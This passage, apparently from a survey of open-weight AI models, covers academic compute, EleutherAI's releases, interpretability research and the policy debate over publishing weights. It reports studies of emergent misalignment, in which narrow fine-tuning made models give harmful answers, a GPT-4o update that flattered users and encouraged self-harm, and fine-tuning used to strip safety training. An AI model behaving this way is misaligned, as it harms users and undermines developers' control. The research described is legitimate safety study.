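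The study is more convincing about who gained than about why. The 2012 contest made compute more valuable, but it also made AI more profitable, and companies responded by hiring academics. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018. Companies also had large private datasets. To connect the change to compute, they compared the words in different groups' papers and found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than either elite or non-elite universities. A shortage of GPUs at universities could explain this, but so could a shortage of specialists. Elite universities gained almost as much as companies despite having much less compute, so reputation and partnerships probably mattered too.

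*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) identifies which of 650 notable models were in the top quarter by compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams from industry alone produced about 81%. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion weights, 16 came from industry alone and one from academia alone.

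Besiroglu and colleagues recorded the hardware reported in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Teams with industry members used hardware five times as powerful on average, and about 30% of them had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. In a separate analysis of about 1.2 million publications, a 10% rise in compute-related terms such as "GPU" was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams, and a 2.76% fall in language modelling. These are correlations, and the researchers point out that academics may also prefer topics that need less compute.

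Academics increasingly worked with models that companies had already trained. In 2018, Google released the weights of BERT, a language model for tasks such as classifying text and answering questions. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. This work was cheap, but academics could study only the models that companies chose to release.

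Neither study reports how many people worked on AI safety or whether the compute divide kept anyone out of it. Both cover AI research as a whole, most of which is about making systems more capable or more useful. Like Juric and colleagues' count, the conference data leave out work that appeared only on forums. Bucknall and Trager's interviews about access to models are more relevant, but they covered only a few researchers. The spread of ready-made models may have helped some safety researchers by letting them study a capable network without paying to train it.

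Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. But in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues tested what academics could train on the GPUs they had. They estimated that four GPUs could train a billion-weight language model from the Pythia family in 18 days. The original developers, a volunteer group that Leahy had helped to start, had used 64 GPUs for three days.

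### EleutherAI

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. Outsiders could use the model only through an API, and at first only with the company's approval. Years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over releasing weights, though not all his colleagues agreed (Willison, 2025).

In July 2020, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a group on the chat service Discord to build a free equivalent of GPT-3. They soon named it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for freedom. Anyone could join the server and offer to help, and most contributors worked in their spare time. Leahy later founded Conjecture, an AI safety company.

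The volunteers needed training data first, because OpenAI had not released its own. At the end of 2020 they published the Pile, a dataset of about 825 gibibytes of text, more than 20 times the size of GPT-2's training data. It combined 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, court opinions, film subtitles and web pages. Researchers who used it could check what text a model had been trained on, which was impossible with GPT-3. One of the sources, Books3, consisted of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and its host took it offline in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

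Donors provided the compute for each of the group's main models:

| Model | Release | Weights in the largest version | Framework | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | TensorFlow | Google's research programme |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | JAX | Google's research programme |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | PyTorch | CoreWeave, a cloud company |
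| Pythia | 2023 | 12 billion | PyTorch | Stability AI |

GPT-J performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. EleutherAI trained a larger model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on 96 GPUs. It was probably the largest model of its kind with public weights when it came out, but it was less than an eighth of the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI had set out to copy GPT-3 but never trained a model as large. In 2023 the group became a non-profit institute with paid staff, which suggests that such work is hard to sustain on spare time and borrowed machines.

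#### Pythia's checkpoints

EleutherAI designed Pythia for people who wanted to study how a language model learns, whereas the earlier models were mainly for people who wanted to use one. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version without duplicate documents. All models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same text in the same order.

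The team saved 154 checkpoints of every model. One is the untrained network, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 were saved every 1,000 steps until the end of training. The early checkpoints are close together because a network changes fastest at the start. At two bytes per weight, the largest model's checkpoints fill about 3.7 terabytes.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model can recite someone's home address. With an ordinary open-weight model, she can confirm that it recites the address but can't find out when it learned to. With Pythia, she can find the training step at which the address appeared, say step 80,500, and test the checkpoints from steps 80,000 and 81,000. If only the later one can recite the address, the model probably learned it from that passage. She can then run the same test on a smaller Pythia model, which had been trained on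 exactly the same text by that point, so a different result is probably due to its size. The smallest models run on a laptop, and researchers have since used the family to study memorisation, bias and how networks work internally.

#### The safety case for releasing the models, and the objections

Leahy had withheld his GPT-2 in 2019, but in *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021) he argued that releasing one would be good for AI safety. He believed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous and that independent researchers needed large models to study the problem. In his view, OpenAI had already done most of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed every wealthy company and government that scale worked. He expected that a smaller public copy would teach them little more but would help independent researchers a great deal.

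Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) gave similar reasons in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. They added that governments and large companies were much more likely than individuals to use a language model to cause large-scale harm, so giving only those groups access would not prevent it. They accepted that the release might speed up work on more capable systems, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. They estimated neither the risk nor the benefits, and their judgement depends heavily on how many people would use the model for safety research.

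Critics were more worried about individuals and small groups. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), McGuffie and Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute found that GPT-3 was considerably better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text. They thought that OpenAI's API controls were strong and that an unregulated copy would be more dangerous. EleutherAI was trying to build one. OpenAI could cut off an API customer who generated propaganda, but EleutherAI had no way to stop someone who had downloaded GPT-J.

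In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher gave the critics an example. He fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism, and let the resulting bots write thousands of posts there. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning him. The extra harm was probably small, because the board was already full of such material, but one person had turned a research model into a source of automated abuse without much difficulty. Hugging Face blocked downloads of Kilcher's model. GPT-J stayed online, so anyone who collected the same posts could have made a similar model.

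## Safety research on open weights outside the companies, 2020 to 2026

Kilcher could build his 4chan bots because GPT-J's weights were public. Public weights also let people outside the AI companies study the internals of language models and run experiments on them. Some of this research needed only a Colab notebook, while other projects depended on grants, donated compute and tools the companies had released for free.

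### The logit lens on GPT-2

In August 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posted a simple way to watch GPT-2 arrive at a prediction. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes the post as the first attempt to interpret the inner workings of a GPT-like model.

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and for each token, every layer passes a list of 1,600 numbers to the next. After the last layer, the model compares this list with a stored list for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token. Nostalgebraist applied this final step to the lists from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there.

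Suppose each list had only two numbers, with (2, 0) stored for "million" and (1, 2) for a comma. The model scores a token by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. If a middle layer produces (3, 1), "million" scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and the comma scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, so "million" is ahead. If the last layer produces (2, 3), "million" scores 4 and the comma scores 8, so the model predicts a comma.

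GPT-2 did much the same with the words "model with 175", from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Its best guess at an earlier layer was "million" and its final guess was a comma, but the correct next word was "billion". In most of the examples, the model had narrowed down the options by the middle layers, and the later layers refined the guess. But when a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the correct guess for the second "plasma" appeared only in the last layers.

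The method requires no training, and readers could try it on their own text in a Colab notebook. It requires access to the numbers inside the model, which OpenAI's API for GPT-3 did not provide. OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 only nine months earlier.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one sample text, its predictions for a GPT-Neo model made no sense before layer 21. One reason is that different layers can represent the same information in different ways, so a step designed for the last layer may misread an earlier one. The tuned lens corrects this by adding a small trained translation for each layer. Researchers found both failures because they could download and compare several model families.

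### Sparse autoencoders on Pythia

Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature might be "this is a legal term" or "this is an apostrophe". In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried to recover such features from two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights.

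They ran a Pythia model on text from the Pile and saved the activations at one layer, which gave them between 5 and 50 million lists of numbers. They then trained a second, much smaller network, the sparse autoencoder, to describe each list as a sum of a few features:

feature strengths = ReLU(M × activations + b)

rebuilt activations = Mᵀ × feature strengths

error = squared rebuilding error + α × sum of feature strengths

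Each row of the grid M holds one feature, b is a list of constants, and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Pythia-70M's lists have 512 numbers, so an autoencoder twice that size has 1,024 features. The last term penalizes using many features at once, and the researchers choose its weight, α.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations perfectly as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, with strengths that add up to 7, or as 5 times the third feature alone, with a strength of 5. The penalty is smaller when it uses the third feature alone. Over millions of examples, this pushes the autoencoder towards features that occur separately in the text.

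Cunningham and colleagues had too many features to interpret by hand, so they asked GPT-4 to describe a feature from passages that activated it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other passages. Each feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, with 1 as a perfect match. A feature for the number 5 scored 0.57, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the features scored higher than those from four alternative methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

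They also tested whether the model used the features. Removing one apostrophe feature mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as expected if the feature helps to write words like "let's". In another test, the model had to complete a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob. The researchers copied in feature strengths from a version with Vanessa in Bob's place. They needed to change fewer features to shift the prediction than with a standard statistical method.

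The features missed much of the information in the model's activations. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with versions rebuilt from the features, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later found that automated scores of this kind do not separate a trained network from one with random weights, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. The tests in which researchers changed a feature and watched the output are more convincing.

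Each training run took less than an hour on a single A40, a data-centre GPU. The five authors' affiliations included EleutherAI, the mentoring programme MATS and two small safety organisations. The three lead authors gave Gmail addresses, and two of the five authors had grants. CoreWeave supplied EleutherAI's compute, and OpenAI donated credits for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The project was therefore independent of the companies' research plans, but it used their models.

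### Emergent misalignment in small open models

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Models trained on comparable harmless data did not. Their best-known results came from GPT-4o, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, so the discovery did not depend on open weights alone.

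Open weights mattered more for the follow-up work. Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller open models, including one with half a billion weights. They trained the models on datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Other researchers could then save a model every few steps during training and look for when its behavior changed.

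In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and two colleagues repeated one of these experiments to find out whether the damage could be undone. The researchers, from the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon University, used Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 14 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 28 gigabytes, so they fit on one H100.

Rao and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained a small addition to them, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A grid of 5,000 × 5,000 weights has 25 million entries. The smallest kind of LoRA adapter for this grid has one column and one row of 5,000 numbers each. Multiplying every number in the column by every number in the row gives a change for all 25 million weights, but training adjusts only 10,000 numbers. The team tried both a single adapter of this kind and a larger setup with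 adapters throughout the model.

Their data were 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and tried the reverse order too. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini rated each of the 400 answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish.

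Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, and it quickly became misaligned. Training on just 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse this, and the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the risky answers again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

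Rao and colleagues also looked for the sudden turn in the adapter's weights that Turner's group had linked to misalignment, but it did not consistently match the model's behaviour. They concluded that the evidence for emergent misalignment was less robust than earlier papers had claimed. They did reproduce the basic effect, so their criticism applies mostly to the claims about quick repair and internal warning signs. They relied on one model and one automated judge, and most of the results come from financial advice.

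A developer who had tried the 40-example fix on a real product might have believed that it worked. Two university groups found the mistake using a model that anyone can download. They could not have checked the internal warning sign through an API without access to the weights.

### The shared tools

Each of these projects needed code to read or change a model's activations. PyTorch allows this through hooks, small functions that run when data reaches a chosen layer. A researcher has to find the right layer in someone else's program, write the hook, attach it and remove it afterwards. Doing this for dozens of layers is tedious, and layer names differ between models.

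TransformerLens, a free library from 2022, gives users named access points throughout many common language models. Its creator, Neel Nanda, had left Anthropic's interpretability team to work independently and found the free tools frustrating. He later joined Google DeepMind. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, took a different approach. Their library, nnsight, lets users change an existing PyTorch model with a few lines of ordinary Python. Once the user has loaded Llama 3.1 8B and picked a layer, this is enough to change three neurons:

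```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The second line sets the three neurons to 10 at the last token, which reverses the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie". The same change takes six lines with PyTorch hooks.

Setting `remote=True` sends a description of the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service that keeps large models loaded on its GPUs, where many researchers can use the same copy at once. If NDIF is hosting Llama 3.1 405B at the time, someone with a laptop can change the model's activations without renting eight or twelve H100s.

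Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, most of whom work at Northeastern University, built the service because interpretability research was lagging behind the available models. They examined 184 papers and recorded the largest open model studied in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. Stronger open models were already available. The team suggests that the engineering work discouraged researchers from using them, but small models are also cheaper and easier to understand, so some researchers may have had good reasons to choose them.

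Cunningham and colleagues could train a sparse autoencoder for a small model in an hour, but a thorough study of a larger model needs one for every part of every layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Gemma Scope* that the compute required was limiting research outside industry. The team, all at Google DeepMind, trained and released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. The work used more than 20% of the compute that went into GPT-3. It would have taken about 20 years on a single GPU that would have needed about 100 years to train GPT-3. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, far more than a typical university group could store.

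A follow-up release in December 2025 covered every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. To produce it, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained autoencoders with more than a trillion weights in total. Outside researchers can use these autoencoders instead of training their own. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, used the release to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

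People who don't program can browse many of these features on Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced in March 2024. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* notes that visitors can explore Gemma's features there. They can look up a feature, read the passages that activate it and see whether its description seems right.

These tools save researchers a lot of programming and computing, but they influence what people study. A student with one GPU has a strong reason to choose a Gemma model, because Google has already trained the autoencoders. If Gemma models have unusual properties, many researchers may mistake them for general facts about language models. Lieberum and colleagues warn that researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder, so flaws in a free set can affect every study that uses it.

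### What published research does with open weights

The case studies were chosen for being interesting, so they are a poor guide to what most researchers do. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) looked at a broader range of work to find out which kinds of research need downloadable weights. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

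Researchers picked eight families of open models: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3, Qwen and Qwen1.5. For each family, they searched a database of scholarly articles for papers that named it in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited. That came to 557 papers, or 516 without duplicates. They excluded papers that only mentioned a model or only sent it prompts. The remaining 258 papers (242 without duplicates) used the weights in ways that closed models did not allow.

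| Use of the model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent, through some APIs |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other changes to the model | 16% | No |
| Continued pre-training on large amounts of text | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No |

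The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. A project might compress a model and then fine-tune it to recover some of the lost ability.

Miller and colleagues also reviewed about 200 papers on closed models. All 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the models without fine-tuning them. The team had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. By June 2025, that API accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, half the earlier limit, and showed users only a few measures of progress.

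About 87% of the open-model papers had at least one author from a university or another educational organisation, and 50% had one from a company. About 35% were collaborations between universities and companies. Americans contributed to roughly 65% of the papers and researchers in China to 38%. The academic share fits the idea that open models help people who can't afford to train their own, but Miller and colleagues caution that academics are also the most likely to publish.

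#### What the sample leaves out

These figures describe research in general. Most of the papers are in computer science and AI, and the study doesn't include a count of those about safety. Some are clearly about safety. In one, researchers in Singapore edited a few layers of Llama 2 and Mistral to make the models harder to trick into harmful answers. In another, a different group designed images that could control a model's output more than 80% of the time. Other papers were about teaching models chemistry or helping them run on phones.

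The search also missed the kind of safety research described in this section. The logit lens appeared in a blog post, and the title and abstract of the sparse autoencoder paper name none of the eight families. Miller and colleagues chose popular, high-scoring models, which excluded research models such as Pythia and OLMo. American models are overrepresented, and the newest models are missing because papers take time to gather citations. The list of uses is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, since a different sample would change the percentages but would be unlikely to show that a model can be compressed through an API.

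The study is therefore good evidence that weights allow a wider range of experiments, but it can't show how many independent researchers used them.

### Millidge's case for open models

In November 2023, the researcher Beren Millidge argued that almost every open release of model weights so far had helped alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many people in AI safety have thought that such releases do more harm than good. Millidge had first-hand experience, as Cunningham and colleagues say that an earlier report he wrote with Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun motivated their work on sparse autoencoders.

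He expected progress on alignment to come from many practical experiments rather than one theoretical breakthrough. Most of these experiments change a model's weights or activations, so researchers need a copy of the model. He guessed that even the largest companies each had no more than about 50 people working on interpretability and alignment, while universities and hobbyist communities had vastly more people who could contribute. Company researchers might achieve more per person, but they worked in large teams and followed each other's results closely, so outsiders were more likely to try different ideas.

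Millidge imagined that open releases of new large models had been banned from 2019, with BERT as the last one. Researchers could still have studied BERT and image networks, but he thought that without GPT-2 or Llama, the field would have lost almost all its recent interpretability work on language models. It would also have lost many experiments outside the companies on training models with human feedback, which had multiplied in the eight months since Llama's release.

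He did not think open models would always be safe. He thought the models of 2023 could help with scams and propaganda, which existing institutions could handle, but could not threaten humanity's survival. His conclusion depended on open models staying well behind the best closed ones. He would change his mind if open models began to advance the state of the art themselves, or if people released code for capable agents that could escape their users' control and keep themselves running on the internet.

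#### Would the research have happened anyway?

The case studies partly support his thought experiment. The logit lens used GPT-2, and Rao and colleagues' work used Qwen. But the cheapest sparse autoencoder experiments used Pythia-70M, which is smaller than BERT, so a ban on large models might not have affected them. University groups could also have trained small models themselves, though this would have taken time and money that Pythia saved them. Companies might have offered deeper access without releasing the weights, although their record with APIs makes that hard to assume.

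Millidge's further claim that almost nothing could be done to align a model through its inputs and outputs seems too strong. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment with the help of an API, and Miller and colleagues describe a project that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a handful of harmful examples. Prompting can also reveal bias, overconfidence and ways around a model's safeguards. Access to the weights matters most when researchers want to explain such a problem or test a repair inside the model.

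#### Do findings from small models carry over?

An outside researcher's finding is less useful if it applies only to the model they studied. The logit lens failed on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, which shows that even models of the same general design can differ enough to mislead researchers. The risk is greater for behaviour that small models barely show, such as planning a deception over many steps.

Sparse autoencoders are a more encouraging example. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites Cunningham and colleagues' paper alongside a similar one from Anthropic in October 2023 and a larger study from May 2024, in which Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model far larger than Pythia. Small models proved good enough for developing the basic method, although researchers with access to the larger model still had to show that it worked there. A given feature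 in Pythia may not have a counterpart in Claude.

#### How much did the companies contribute?

Anthropic's work on Claude also illustrates how much safety research comes from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues tested an idea, superposition, that came largely from Anthropic researchers, and they used automated scoring that OpenAI researchers had developed. Rao and colleagues recount that another OpenAI team used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature that strongly predicted emergent misalignment.

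Credit is hard to divide between insiders and outsiders, partly because people move between the groups, as Nanda did. Counting papers wouldn't settle it, because one good method can matter more than dozens of minor studies, and companies don't publish everything. Millidge's weaker claim, that outsiders made important contributions they could not have made without access to weights, has much better support than his guess that they did most of the work.

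#### Open models and more capable AI

Open models help people make AI more capable as well as safer. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2 to test FlashAttention, a new way for a model to relate distant parts of a text. It saved memory and sped up training, and at least seven other papers in Miller and colleagues' sample used it. Compression also makes models cheaper to run, which helps a student with one GPU as well as a criminal who wants to avoid a company's monitoring.

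Millidge accepted that open releases would draw more people into improving models' capabilities. But he argued that companies had strong commercial reasons to do this work anyway and could do it on their own closed models, while most outside alignment research would stop without public weights. His argument is plausible for interpretability but less convincing for general improvements such as FlashAttention, which companies can adopt as soon as outsiders publish them. The CSET study doesn't sort its papers by purpose, so it can't show whether safety or capability research gained more.

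Even if safety research gained more in 2023, the balance could change as open models improve. By early 2026 they trailed the best closed models by less than a year on prominent tests, so the gap that Millidge's argument relied on was much smaller.

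## The dispute over wide access to capable models, 2022 to 2026

As open-weight models came closer to the best closed ones, researchers, companies and governments argued over whether developers should keep publishing weights. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 had mostly interested specialists. An image generator in 2022 and a leaked language model in 2023 brought the argument to a much wider audience.

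### Stable Diffusion and Llama

In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI had a comparable model, DALL-E 2, but people could use it only through OpenAI's service and under its rules. Stable Diffusion ran on a consumer graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Its filter for explicit pictures was a separate program that users could switch off. Artists and hobbyists quickly adapted the model to new styles, and some people used it to make sexual images of real women without their consent.

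Meta was more cautious with Llama. In February 2023 it announced language models in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama's release as evidence that developers can hardly enforce limits on who gets the weights. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops, and a team at Stanford had turned one into a chatbot for less than $600. Two US senators wrote to ask Meta how it had assessed the risks. In July, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

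### What changes once weights are public

A company can withdraw a closed model if problems appear after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, in the same way. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

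Developers also can't see what people do with a downloaded model, whereas the provider of an API can look for suspicious requests and close accounts. Licences can forbid certain uses, but they are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though the licence forbade this.

Finally, people can remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

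Much of the appeal of open weights comes from the same loss of control. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides, for all its users, what counts as acceptable behaviour. Open weights also save other people the cost of training. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU hours, which would have cost about $6 million at $1.80 an hour, and anyone could build on the result for free. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this does much to reduce concentration in the chip market, and they note that developers of open models usually miss out on the user feedback that helps companies improve closed ones.

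### The case for withholding some models

Elizabeth Seger, who had led the study of what companies mean by "democratising AI", argued for restraint with a different group later in 2023. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open source had done much more good than harm, both in ordinary software and in most AI so far. But they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because those models could help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

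Shevlane and Dafoe had already doubted that publication helps defenders in AI as it often does in software. Seger and colleagues gave four reasons to expect that publishing highly capable models would help attackers more:

- Attackers can disable the safeguards and may be able to add dangerous abilities.
- Having the weights helps attackers to find weaknesses they would not easily have discovered otherwise.
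- Finding flaws in a model takes a lot of time and money, and the remedy is often unclear.
- Nobody can make other people install a corrected model, and a criminal has good reason to keep the old one.

Seger and colleagues also thought that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways. A company could release a model in stages, give vetted researchers deep access without letting them copy it, or give the public a say in how it develops AI. They admitted that these alternatives have shortcomings, and later experience supports this. In 2025, the CSET researchers found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service still allowed users to do far less than they could with a downloaded model. The alternatives depend on companies giving outsiders access, which companies have often been reluctant to do.

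Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess what a model could do both at release and after someone had modified it. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, for instance through licensing, liability or fines. Their case was mostly a forecast, since they thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level that worried them most. Critics therefore asked for evidence that open models were making anything worse.

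### Testing for marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues tried to describe such evidence. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, but others were at universities and non-profits. They argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with web searches, older software and closed models. An open language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but the added risk is small if the same information is on Wikipedia.

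Their test has six steps. The table applies them to sexual images of real people made without consent, following Kapoor and colleagues' analysis from early 2024.

| Step | What it asks | Answer for non-consensual sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, make images of public figures and people they know |
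| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Already serious: people used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Websites remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removal across platforms |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | People can adapt a model to one person and share it, and beginners can then use it easily |
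| 5. Ease of defence | Can society adapt? | Only partly: the models run on phones and laptops, but websites can remove the adapted models and the images |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | Existing models will stay in circulation whatever safeguards future ones have, and some sharing happens in private |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models pose a considerable marginal risk here. They reached the opposite conclusion about tools that automatically search software for security flaws. Attackers already had such tools in 2024, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model. Their conclusion depended on defenders continuing to have better tools than attackers.

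They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different harm, and found that six had not completed all the steps. The missing steps help explain why people disagreed so much, though they don't make the studies wrong. One researcher might show that a model can write a convincing scam email, while another replies that spam filters would catch it, and neither has measured how many more people would lose money.

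The test has weaknesses, some of which its designers acknowledge. It doesn't weigh the added harm against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its result also depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by only 5% compared with the model before. After ten releases the chance is 63% higher, even though each release looked almost harmless. Developers can catch this cumulative increase by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2022.

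#### Evidence on sexual images since 2022

Later research supports the conclusion about sexual images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, identified nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable models adapted to produce images of particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. The download figure doesn't measure the number of victims or images, and not every user made sexual images, but many of the models were plainly intended for that. In May 2025 Civitai, the best-known site for sharing such models, banned those depicting real people, under pressure from payment companies.

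The same kind of software has made child sexual abuse material easier to produce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making it with AI. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, examined one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. These figures cover only that forum, not the whole internet.

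Closed models can also cause this harm on a large scale. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The safety of a closed model therefore depends on its owner. But the company was able to restrict the feature after the outcry, which nobody could have done to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's laptops.

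### The US decision to monitor

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a government report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, prepared it. In July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks in powerful open models but not to restrict them for now. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared this approach with two others, restricting the weights immediately and simply accepting or promoting openness.

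The agency largely adopted the marginal-risk approach. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would have made it harder to gather that evidence, because outsiders would have had fewer models to study. NTIA's *Recommendations* instead proposed that the government collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed and the added risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Possible actions ranged from better spam filters to a ban on publishing certain weights.

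NTIA warned against using size alone to decide which models to monitor. Biden's order had defined the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of weights. Months later, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests. The agency also noted that a personal computer is enough to make a deepfake video.

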